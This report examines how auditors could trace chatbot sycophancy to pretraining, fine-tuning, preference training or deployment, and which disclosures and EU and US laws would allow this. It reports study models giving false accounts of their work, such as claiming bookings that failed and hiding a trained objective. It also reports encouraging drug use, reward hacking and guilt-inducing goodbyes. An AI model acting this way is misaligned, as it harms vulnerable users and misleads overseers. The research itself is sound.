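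Højmark and colleagues stress that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, uninfluenced by any belief about a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward, but the habit could have formed without any beliefs about a grader. If a flattering chatbot showed no gap on this test, the reward could still have caused its flattery.

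An outsider could run the test on an open model, but on a commercial chatbot they would need the company's permission to fine-tune copies. The o3 study used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint for the coding tests alone. Telling the chatbot in a message what a grader rewards is a poor substitute for fine-tuning, because systems may behave differently when tested. A small gap can also mean that the model did not learn what the documents said. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run, although inferring a reward from replies alone would have revealed even less about that growth.

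### A model's own account of its training

Asking a chatbot why it flatters users is the easiest way to investigate the flattery, but its answer is less credible because chatbots are bad at even describing their own behaviour accurately.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine kinds of test. In one, a model predicted how often it would abandon correct answers on school and university subjects when the user objected. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28). Their answers therefore seem to reflect general knowledge about AI. They also predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in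 general.

Training can also change a model's behaviour without making it better at reporting the change. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes raised its compliance from 4% to 90%. When asked to list its constraints, the model scored 0.48 out of 5 before training and 0.16 after.

A model that correctly explains the cause of its behaviour can stop doing so after further training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, asked their copy of the auditing-game model why it gave probabilities in two formats. Before they trained it to conceal its objective, it correctly attributed this to biases in reward models. Afterwards it called the format "a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful", although the cause had not changed.

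Even the true explanation is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers could also get it from a version of the model that had read the invented documents but had not yet been trained to exploit the errors. The explanation came from the documents, so the model could have given it without having the habit.

Commercial chatbots were probably trained on many articles about human raters rewarding agreement. A chatbot can repeat that explanation for its flattery even if the flattery came from example answers in its training data, or from a company that wanted it to flatter users. If it would give the same explanation in each case, the explanation is not evidence of the cause.

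*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examines what chatbots say about being conscious and proposes two conditions for treating such a statement as evidence. The statement must be about the machine that produces it, and the reported state must have helped cause the statement. Both conditions also help in judging chatbots' claims about their training. A chatbot's account of how chatbots in general learn to flatter fails the first condition, and its repetition of an article about human raters fails the second.

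Šekrst also argues that if a company has trained a chatbot to deny being conscious, the denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's denial that its developer wanted flattery deserves no more weight than an admission that the developer did.

A chatbot's account can still help auditors decide where to look. In the auditing game, the third team got the words "Oxford study" from the model's replies and could then check them against the training data.

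## What training checkpoints reveal in open models

Researchers know what causes a planted behaviour because they put it there themselves. Some developers publish enough about a model's training for outsiders to study behaviours that nobody planted. They release a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each training stage, and often the training data too. An outsider can then give every checkpoint the same test and see after which stage a behaviour first appears.

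### Testing every stage of one model

Tülu 3 is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Ai2 first fine-tuned the base model on example answers, then used preference training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could check. Anyone can download the model as it stood after each step.

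Yang and colleagues gave each version three tests of sycophancy. The first counts how often the model gives up a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argues against it. The second counts how often the model agrees with a user who states a view on politics, philosophy or language research and asks what it thinks. A model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time. The third scores replies to personal dilemmas and loaded statements for habits such as validating the user and avoiding direct advice.

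| Tülu 3, sycophantic replies | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters the user about personal matters | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Tülu 3's behaviour changed differently on each of the three tests. During fine-tuning and preference training, it became less likely to give up correct answers but more likely to side with the user's opinions. Its flattery about personal matters rose sharply during fine-tuning and then barely changed.

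Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on two other open models, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned version's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained version's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test, where an unbiased model would score about 50%. Tülu 3's score on that test rose 19.9 points between the base and preference-trained versions, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training. OLMo 3's largest rise on the same test, 11.7 points, came during the final reinforcement learning, after preference training.

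### Where sycophancy appears

Two studies from October 2026 compared many more checkpoints. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. It measured how strongly each model preferred its own answer (the lead) and how much a user's suggestion reduced that lead (the push), as well as counting changed answers. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

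Suppose a suggestion pushes two models two units towards a different answer. If the original answer led by one unit in the first model and by five in the second, only the first model switches, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Post-training made these leads about 2 to 20 times larger, so a trained model can change its answers less often than its base model without being any harder to influence.

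Every base model already shifted toward claims made in the question, and it shifted more for a professor's claim than for one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of suggestions, and in 196 of 200 cases the same suggestion had the stronger effect on both the base and released models. Some of this effect was not deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, moved the models at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B.

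The tendency to give up an answer during a conversation developed differently. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up more answers than its base model, even after allowing for how firmly it had held them. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned version gave up answers most often, and preference training reduced this tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every stage.

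*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. The researchers showed each model a short first-person story and supplied its first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagreed or said something neutral, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers subtracted the result for neutral replies from the result for disagreement, because models often change their verdicts without pressure. One OLMo 3 checkpoint did so 46% of the time.

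In most of these training histories, the models already yielded to users before post-training. When the developers of OLMo 3 added instruction data late in pretraining, the increase in reversals caused by a user's opposing opinion grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, this figure stayed low until fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 histories, post-training typically raised or lowered it by about 11 points.

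Both studies found that models defer to stated opinions before post-training, but they disagree about when models start giving up earlier answers. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Yao and colleagues challenged the model's own answers to factual questions with a plain objection that named no alternative. Huang and Cai supplied the first answer themselves, and their main figures come from users who state the opposite view. When Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative, the Llama 3.1 base model also switched about half the time. But Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 also became more likely to yield to a plain objection before post-training, so the wording cannot explain the whole difference.

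Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 dropped correct answers from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage, but their simulated users gave reasons and citations, and the fine-tuned model already gave way about 60% of the time before preference training. No single training stage causes sycophancy in all these models, or even every kind of sycophancy in one of them.

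The stage at which a change appears can also depend on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied a model's answers were in two versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same kinds of training on different data. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning and 4% during preference training. The Instruct version lost 38% and 23%. Preference training probably did little to the Think version because fine-tuning had left little variety to lose. Similarly, if fine-tuning has already made a chatbot flatter people in nearly every reply, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the preference training that follows does not encourage flattery.

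### How training amplifies raters' bias

Shapira and colleagues' theory explains both how preference training can amplify raters' mild taste for agreement and why it can instead reduce sycophancy. Training increases agreement with a false claim exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the reference model's agreeing replies than among its correcting ones, where r is the reward and β is how hard the developer optimises. Under light optimisation, this means that agreement increases when the agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

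Raters create a gap between the groups when they choose between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. The reward favours agreement if the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply average above zero across all such pairs, provided that the raters' choices fit the formula used to train the reward model.

Light optimisation can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it most of the time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is very bad. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is 0.9 × ln(60/40) + 0.1 × ln(1/99), or about −0.09, so agreement falls slightly.

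Heavier optimisation reverses the result. If the reference model agrees in 20% of its replies and every correcting reply has a reward of zero, agreement rises to 25% at β = 1, where the average of e^(βr) is 1.35 for agreeing replies and 1 for correcting ones. At β = 5, agreement reaches 63%, because training has removed the terrible agreeing replies and made the pleasant ones more common. A company could therefore see no problem in a short trial run and still produce a flattering chatbot by training for longer on the same ratings.

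To measure how often public reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions containing a user's mistake. The agreeing replies received a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

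These results fit the mixed findings from the checkpoints, since preference training should increase agreement on some questions and reduce it on others. But the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. The researchers also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate replies to their own questions, because they may hold the mistaken belief that the reply should correct. Chatbot users do this when they give a reply a thumbs-up.

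Blank and colleagues checked whether this mechanism explained the rise in OLMo 3, and it apparently didn't. The preferred answers in OLMo 3's training data agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. An auditor who knew only that sycophancy had risen during preference training might have wrongly concluded that the training data favoured agreement.

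### Tracing a habit to its data

Blank and colleagues found a better explanation by retraining the model. Ai2 had produced about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs by treating answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and answers from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to drop a correct answer under pressure. OLMo 3 dropped correct answers 35% of the time after training on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when the preferred and rejected labels were swapped.

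The researchers also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The trained models' sycophancy rose with the difference in sycophancy between the model that wrote the preferred answers and the one that wrote the rejected answers. That difference explained 76% of the variation. Larger answer-writing models were often both more sycophantic and more capable, so the correlation may partly reflect ability.

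Reading the data would not have revealed this cause. Of about 260,000 examples, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour didn't reduce it. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase, which means much of the effect came from the contrast between the two writers.

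The contrast also weakens one of Yang and colleagues' arguments for blaming fine-tuning. They point out that their three models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and that the two kinds of example looked about equally sycophantic on average. But a model can learn something from a preference pair that it wouldn't learn from either answer alone, so counting examples can understate the effect of preference training.

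In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, and that models learn accidental patterns in how these collections fit together. They built one tool to find odd behaviours and another to trace where they came from.

The search tool, SURF, needs only black-box access. It combines features such as "formal language" or "a question about history" into hundreds of test prompts, and another language model scores the replies for a chosen fault. The next round uses more of the features that produced high scores. The tracing tool, TURF, starts from a faulty reply and searches the training data for the 1,000 closest matches to the feature that made it faulty. It then counts which features recur in the prompts paired with those matches.

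SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code nobody had asked for. Of the 1,000 training examples TURF found with similar replies, 831 had formally worded prompts. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in one collection of coding exercises.

Murray and colleagues went further in studying why Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 11,000 prompts meant to teach it to challenge false premises and be less sycophantic. Around 250 of them asked when someone had invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The researchers retrained the model with different numbers of these examples. Removing them, or adding examples with true inventions, made the false denials less common.

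Those examples were therefore a training cause of the denials. Given the collection's purpose, it is also very unlikely that Ai2 wanted the result, so in this case outsiders could answer the questions of both cause and intention. The main limitation is that the tracing covered only fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues found early signs that later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken such habits.

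A habit common in commercial models can also be too rare in open ones for their checkpoints to explain it. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which many Chinese readers regard as a sign of chatbot writing. Five commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in a sample of human writing. Twelve open checkpoints used it between 0 and 1.41 times, and ten of them were below 0.5.

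The "not X, but Y" construction became more common after fine-tuning in all five open model families. It became more common again after preference training in the two families where Peng and colleagues could test this. Preferred answers were more likely to contain it than rejected ones, by 15% in the preference data for Tülu 3 and 27% in the data for OLMo 2. Three of five public reward models usually scored "not X, but Y" higher than the same content in the order "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary.

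These results make it plausible that models use the construction because training rewarded it. But no open model came close to the highest commercial rates, so something else must differ. Commercial developers may optimise harder for a similar preference, or fine-tune on examples full of the construction. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is observational and that testing the cause would require retraining models.

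### Re-creating the suspected cause

Researchers without a company's data can train their own model with the reward they suspect caused a behaviour and see whether the behaviour appears. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this for user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst.

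Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged a simulated user recovering from heroin addiction to take the drug before a stressful evening. In another setting, it told users it had made bookings when the booking system had failed, because honest error messages earned worse ratings.

In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the model could read notes about each user's character. It learned to encourage such behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as the original model.

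This result complicates the use of memory in outside audits. An auditor who switched off such a chatbot's memory would see the flattery disappear and might blame the memory feature. The flattery would have required the notes, but the reward had taught the model to use them to flatter. An auditor who tested only new accounts might not see the flattery at all.

Attempts to fix the problem could also hide its origin. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of booking. Someone who investigated only the finished model would not see the lying that the reward first produced.

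The study shows that user ratings can cause extreme flattery in a previously well-behaved model. It doesn't show how often real ratings would do so, because the researchers designed situations in which harmful replies earned better ratings. They argue that a small minority of users who favour such replies is enough, which is plausible but depends on whether the model can recognise those users.

The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation of its GPT-4o update more credible, since that update included a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. But the experiment can't show that this reward caused the flattery. Suppose re-creations produced flattery in nine of ten training runs with such a reward, and in six of ten runs with other plausible training data and no such reward. A flattering chatbot would then favour the thumbs-up explanation by only 1.5 to 1. To use re-creation as evidence about a particular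 company, researchers therefore need to re-create the rival causes too.

### From open models to closed chatbots

Huang and Cai found that even models trained from the same base can give in to users on different questions. This is a strong reason for caution when using an open model to infer why a commercial chatbot flatters people, even if the two behave similarly.

Hermes 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 chatbot share a base model. Both judged a story about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. A user's opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's chatbot.

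Huang and Cai then tried to predict which questions would make the final Tülu 3 8B yield most to pressure. After they accounted for how each model answered without pressure, Tülu 3's own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while a model trained separately from the same base removed only 19%. In a similar test on the 70-billion-parameter version, they picked out the fifth of questions on which each model yielded most. About 90% of the checkpoint's top fifth were also in the final model's, compared with about 50% for the separately trained model and about 20% for a random selection. Most open models share neither a base nor any post-training with ChatGPT or Claude, so they may predict those chatbots' behaviour even less well.

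Size is another difference, since most of the detailed tracing used models with three to eight billion parameters. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models of up to 72 billion and found that suggestions still influenced them and that post-training still made them harder to influence. This makes the measurements more credible, but it doesn't show that the same training data or rewards cause flattery in larger commercial models.

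Open models can also inherit habits from closed ones. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 Instruct drew on answers from OpenAI models, including GPT-4. If human ratings had made those models flattering, OLMo 3 could have learned flattery by imitating them, and a stage-by-stage comparison would show it appearing during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this influence. That possibility weakens their argument that flattery from fine-tuning reflects the developer's choices more than people's preferences, because the examples may reflect the preferences of another company's raters.

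Similar faults in open and closed models can still suggest what to investigate. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It said no, then gave 13 as the correct answer. This closely resembles Tülu 3's denial that Franklin invented the lightning rod, so training examples that teach Claude to challenge false claims are a plausible cause. But Murray and colleagues traced the fault in Tülu 3 by searching and changing its training data, and Anthropic has not released the data outsiders would need to do the same for Claude.

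## Which disclosures would make attribution possible

Outsiders could trace a fault in Tülu 3 to a few hundred examples because Ai2 had published the model's training data. Companies that sell chatbots are unlikely to publish theirs, but an auditor may not need all of it. A dated log, a few thousand scores or two pages of instructions could be enough, depending on which explanation the auditor wants to rule out.

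### What each disclosure would test

The easiest disclosure is a dated log of changes, published with the system prompt in force on each date. Auditors could use it to test whether the deployment layer caused the behaviour. xAI's published prompts let reporters change Grok's prompt while keeping everything else the same, but they did not include the old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. A useful log would cover every active instruction, along with changes to memory, filters, routing and the model itself. One line per change is enough, because if flattery jumps on 3 June, for example, an auditor mainly needs to know which component the company changed that day.

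Companies often try out a change with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Publishing separate results for each change could help auditors separate the effects of changes released together, as several were in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. If a company measured only ratings and return visits, it could score a sample of saved replies from both groups with the auditor's rubric and publish how often the behaviour appears in each.

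Launch records can show that managers knew about a behaviour and kept it, which no experiment on the model can establish.

An auditor who can query both the reference model and the final model can often measure the effect of preference training by counting how many of each model's replies contain a phrase, but this works badly for rare phrases. If the reference model wrote "like little goblins" once in 100,000 replies, the auditor would need about a million replies to see it ten times.

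The company could instead run both models on a sentence that the auditor supplies and report the probability of each possible next word. Suppose the probability of "goblins" rose from 0.00002 to 0.004 during preference training, while that of "problems" fell from 0.30 to 0.25. The auditor could calculate from these four numbers alone that training multiplied the odds of "goblins" over "problems" by 240.

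Those numbers cannot show what happened between the two models. Auditors who can query checkpoints can narrow this down, as was done for sycophancy in open models. Storing the checkpoints is cheap, since a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and five checkpoints would fit on one large hard drive. Running them for an auditor costs more, but a company could limit access to a few weeks.

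An interface to the reward model would let auditors test for reward hacking most directly. The auditor submits a message with two replies, and the company returns the score its reward model would have given each one. The auditor can write replies that differ in a single feature, such as whether they contain the word "goblin".

The score would need to combine every signal at its original weight, because flattery can depend on the balance between signals, as it apparently did in GPT-4o. Companies that train directly on preferred and rejected replies have no separate reward model to query, so their auditors would have to rely on probabilities from the two models.

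Reward scores don't explain why the reward favoured a behaviour. To find out why, an auditor needs the company's instructions to raters, any grading rubrics and a sample of the preference data. Together, these show whether the raters followed the instructions or their own tastes.

The auditor should draw the sample at random, because a company could leave out awkward examples. Even a fairly drawn sample can mislead, as one from OLMo 3's preference data would have.

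| Disclosure | Explanation it tests | Cost to the developer | Main risk | Least intrusive form that still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change log and system prompts | Deployment layer | Low | Attackers could study safety instructions | Date and component for every change, with the text of instructions that affect tone or style |
| A/B results and launch records | Which change mattered, and whether the company knew | Low if the records exist | Exposes business plans | Rate of the behaviour in each group, with dated extracts that mention it |
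| Reference-model probabilities | Preference training or an earlier stage | Moderate | Many queries could help a rival copy the model | Probabilities of chosen words in a limited number of sentences |
| Checkpoints | Pretraining, fine-tuning or preference training | Moderate to high | Early versions may answer dangerous requests | Supervised queries, with no access to weights |
| Reward scores | Reward hacking | Moderate | A rival could copy the reward | Which of two replies scored higher, for about 1,000 pairs |
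| Preference data, rater instructions and rubrics | Accident or intention | Low for documents, higher for data | Exposes users' conversations and trade secrets | Full instructions in a secure environment, with counts from a random sample |

### A companion that discourages goodbyes

Companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner, are a good case for combining these disclosures. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with a question. When one participant left for school, his companion said it wanted to hear all about it that night.

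*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) treats warmth and some other features of such systems as deliberate design choices. It suggests that others, such as sycophancy, may emerge from training and then go uncorrected. An auditor would want to know which of these explains a companion chatbot's reluctance to say goodbye.

Outsiders can already measure this reluctance. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a grading prompt for "engagement hooks", such as cliffhangers and remarks like "I thought you forgot about me". *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests whether a chatbot pressures users who have asked to stop. In one of its dialogues, a Google model playing a bartender closes the customer's tab and says good night without arguing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) set out to compare farewells on six apps, including Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers expected not to manipulate users. Such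 a comparison can show that one companion does more than another to keep users from leaving, but it can't show what caused the difference.

Suppose an auditor finds that a companion app discourages users from leaving in 40% of its replies to goodbyes. There are four main explanations. The system prompt may specify a clingy character. The model may have learned from example conversations from romantic fiction. Training may have rewarded long conversations without anyone thinking about goodbyes. Or the company may have intended to delay departures. The company then makes its disclosures one at a time.

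| Disclosure | What the auditor finds | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Change log and system prompt | Without the prompt, the rate is 36% | The prompt is not the main cause |
| Checkpoints | Without the prompt, the rate is 5% after pretraining, 8% after fine-tuning and 36% after preference training | Example conversations alone did not produce the habit |
| Reference-model probabilities | Preference training raised guilt-inducing replies from 2% to 24%, but follow-up questions only from 6% to 12% | Preference training favoured guilt much more than curiosity |
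| Reward scores | In 82% of 500 pairs, the reply that held the user back scored higher than an equally long and affectionate one that didn't | The reward favoured holding people back, not just warmth or length |
| Preference data and instructions | The company marked a reply as "preferred" if the user kept talking, and its instructions never mention goodbyes | The company rewarded longer conversations, but the instructions don't show that it wanted guilt |
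| A/B tests and launch records | Testers complained of "clingy goodbyes" a week before release, and managers went ahead because use had risen | The company knew about the habit and kept it |

The third row uses the same formula as the earlier reward estimates. Replies that let the user go fell from 92% to 64%. Compared with those replies, the reward was about 2.85β higher for guilt and 1.06β higher for follow-up questions. If training had rewarded friendly curiosity in general, follow-up questions should have gained at least as much as guilt.

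*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in the chat logs studied, conversations lasted over 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. This correlation may not be causal, since users who are already attached may both invite such claims and stay longer. But a reward for long conversations could encourage false claims of sentience as well as clingy goodbyes, so another useful check is whether both rose during preference training. If they did, a general reward for conversation would be a better explanation than a specific request for reluctant goodbyes.

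The conclusion about intention could still change if the company's records included a planning memo from before training that set a target for fewer completed goodbyes. The habit would then count as intended. The records show that the company rewarded longer conversations, but the auditor also needs the checkpoints and reward scores to establish that this reward produced the guilt.

Disclosing information in stages also limits how much a company has to reveal. If removing the prompt had cut the rate from 40% to 3%, the auditor could have identified the prompt as the main cause without seeing any preference data.

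### What EU law lets researchers request

EU law gives researchers a formal way to request some of these records. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, well above the Act's threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

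The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain two ways to get data under Article 40 of the Act. Article 40(12) covers data publicly accessible on the service's interface. Researchers at non-profit groups can use it if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Article 40(4) covers data that the company keeps private, and only "vetted" researchers can use it. They must also belong to a research organisation and agree to publish their results free of charge.

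Both routes are limited to research on systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. Research on flattery might therefore qualify, but research on a chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins almost certainly would not.

Article 40(12) is unlikely to reveal much about training, but it could make outside sampling easier. In a decision against X, the Commission found that platforms cannot use their contracts to ban researchers from scraping public data, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. If the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI might have to allow large automated tests. But it is unclear whether a reply that ChatGPT writes for one person counts as publicly accessible.

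Researchers seeking private data apply to a national regulator, not to the company. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides, and for ChatGPT that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to consider first whether public data would meet their needs.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide on an application. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with a deadline and conditions of access. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets.

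If the company disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation, which can add up to 65 working days, though the regulator may decline to take part. If the company thinks the researcher is not entitled to any data at all, it may instead need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to the law firm Matheson. The process could easily last seven months, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Researchers will therefore depend on companies keeping records of withdrawn models.

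The regulation begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that guide its interpretation but aren't binding. Recital 13 gives examples of data that researchers can request. They include the results of A/B tests on new features before release, which could cover trials like OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update on a small group of users. They also include changelogs, but only for content moderation. Recital 28 mentions changelogs as documentation that companies should provide to explain the data they share.

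The examples are not meant to be exhaustive, but they don't include training data, rewards or instructions to raters. Under recital 21, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing a request, though they can justify stricter conditions of access.

### Whether the rules reach chat and reward data

ChatGPT's designation rests on its ability to search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat's designation, which covered its social network but not its messaging. They think OpenAI might still have to assess the chat function as one of the search engine's "related systems".

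Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse argued that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because it meets the same need for information. The main difficulty is that the Act counts a search engine's users by their exposure to indexed information, and a language model has no index in the usual sense, although they think its stored knowledge works in a similar way.

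The boundary may matter less for questions about training. ChatGPT starts a web search automatically when a question seems to need one. If the same model writes answers with and without a search, the same reward shaped both. A researcher studying flattery in answers that use search could therefore request records of that reward. This argument seems reasonable, but regulators may not accept it.

Whether reward data count as "data" is harder to predict. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines the word, and that platforms take it to mean only predefined sets of anonymised, aggregated numbers. On that reading, A/B test results would probably qualify, but instructions to raters would not. A researcher could reply that the Act is meant to help people understand systemic risks, and that rewarding a chatbot for keeping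 distressed users talking is a plausible source of such a risk.

*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an early application to TikTok that touched on a similar issue. The two researchers requested the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its community standards, along with data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The regulator rejected the application, but none of the five reasons listed in the paper was that guidelines are not data. This is only mildly encouraging, because one of the reasons was that the researchers had not justified their data request well enough.

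### How the first requests have fared

Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's data access portal opened, and received the rejection on 19 February 2026. They had applied through the Dutch regulator without realising that the Irish one would decide under Irish law. Their application failed five of the seven criteria, although two members of their team had taken part in a pilot of the process. They did not prove that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start.

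The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features. Regulators had not approved any applications by September, according to a talk that month by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller also found the platforms' catalogues of available data superficial, which makes it hard for researchers to know what to request.

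In one of the applications, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, requested data on how Google's AI-written summaries affect visits to websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that the group was already using its vetted access, but this conflicts with Weller's account two weeks later. AlgorithmWatch itself says only that it requested the data.

The Commission has been more effective at enforcing access to public data. In its case against X, it objected to the company's ban on scraping, restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas. Hajdari reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for failings in content moderation and transparency. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to comply with an approved request, but less reason to help researchers write a good one.

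### What other transparency laws require

AI-specific laws give outsiders little information about why a chatbot behaves as it does. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage serious risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers.

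| Law | Main requirements | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly risk assessments and independent audits, and data on approved request | The public sees the reports, possibly with confidential parts removed, and vetted researchers see the data |
| EU AI Act | A summary of training content, and technical documentation | The public sees the summary, and regulators can request the documentation |
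| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | A safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | The public sees the framework, and the state receives the reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public sees the framework, and the state receives the reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditors see evidence that the public does not |

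The state laws focus on catastrophes. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could follow its safety framework and still train a companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty for leaving. An auditor checking compliance with the framework would have no particular reason to read the instructions given to raters.

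The EU AI Act comes closer by requiring a public summary that lists the sources of a model's training content, including user data and synthetic data. This could reveal that a company had trained on its users' conversations, but not which replies it rewarded during training. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the requirement until August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

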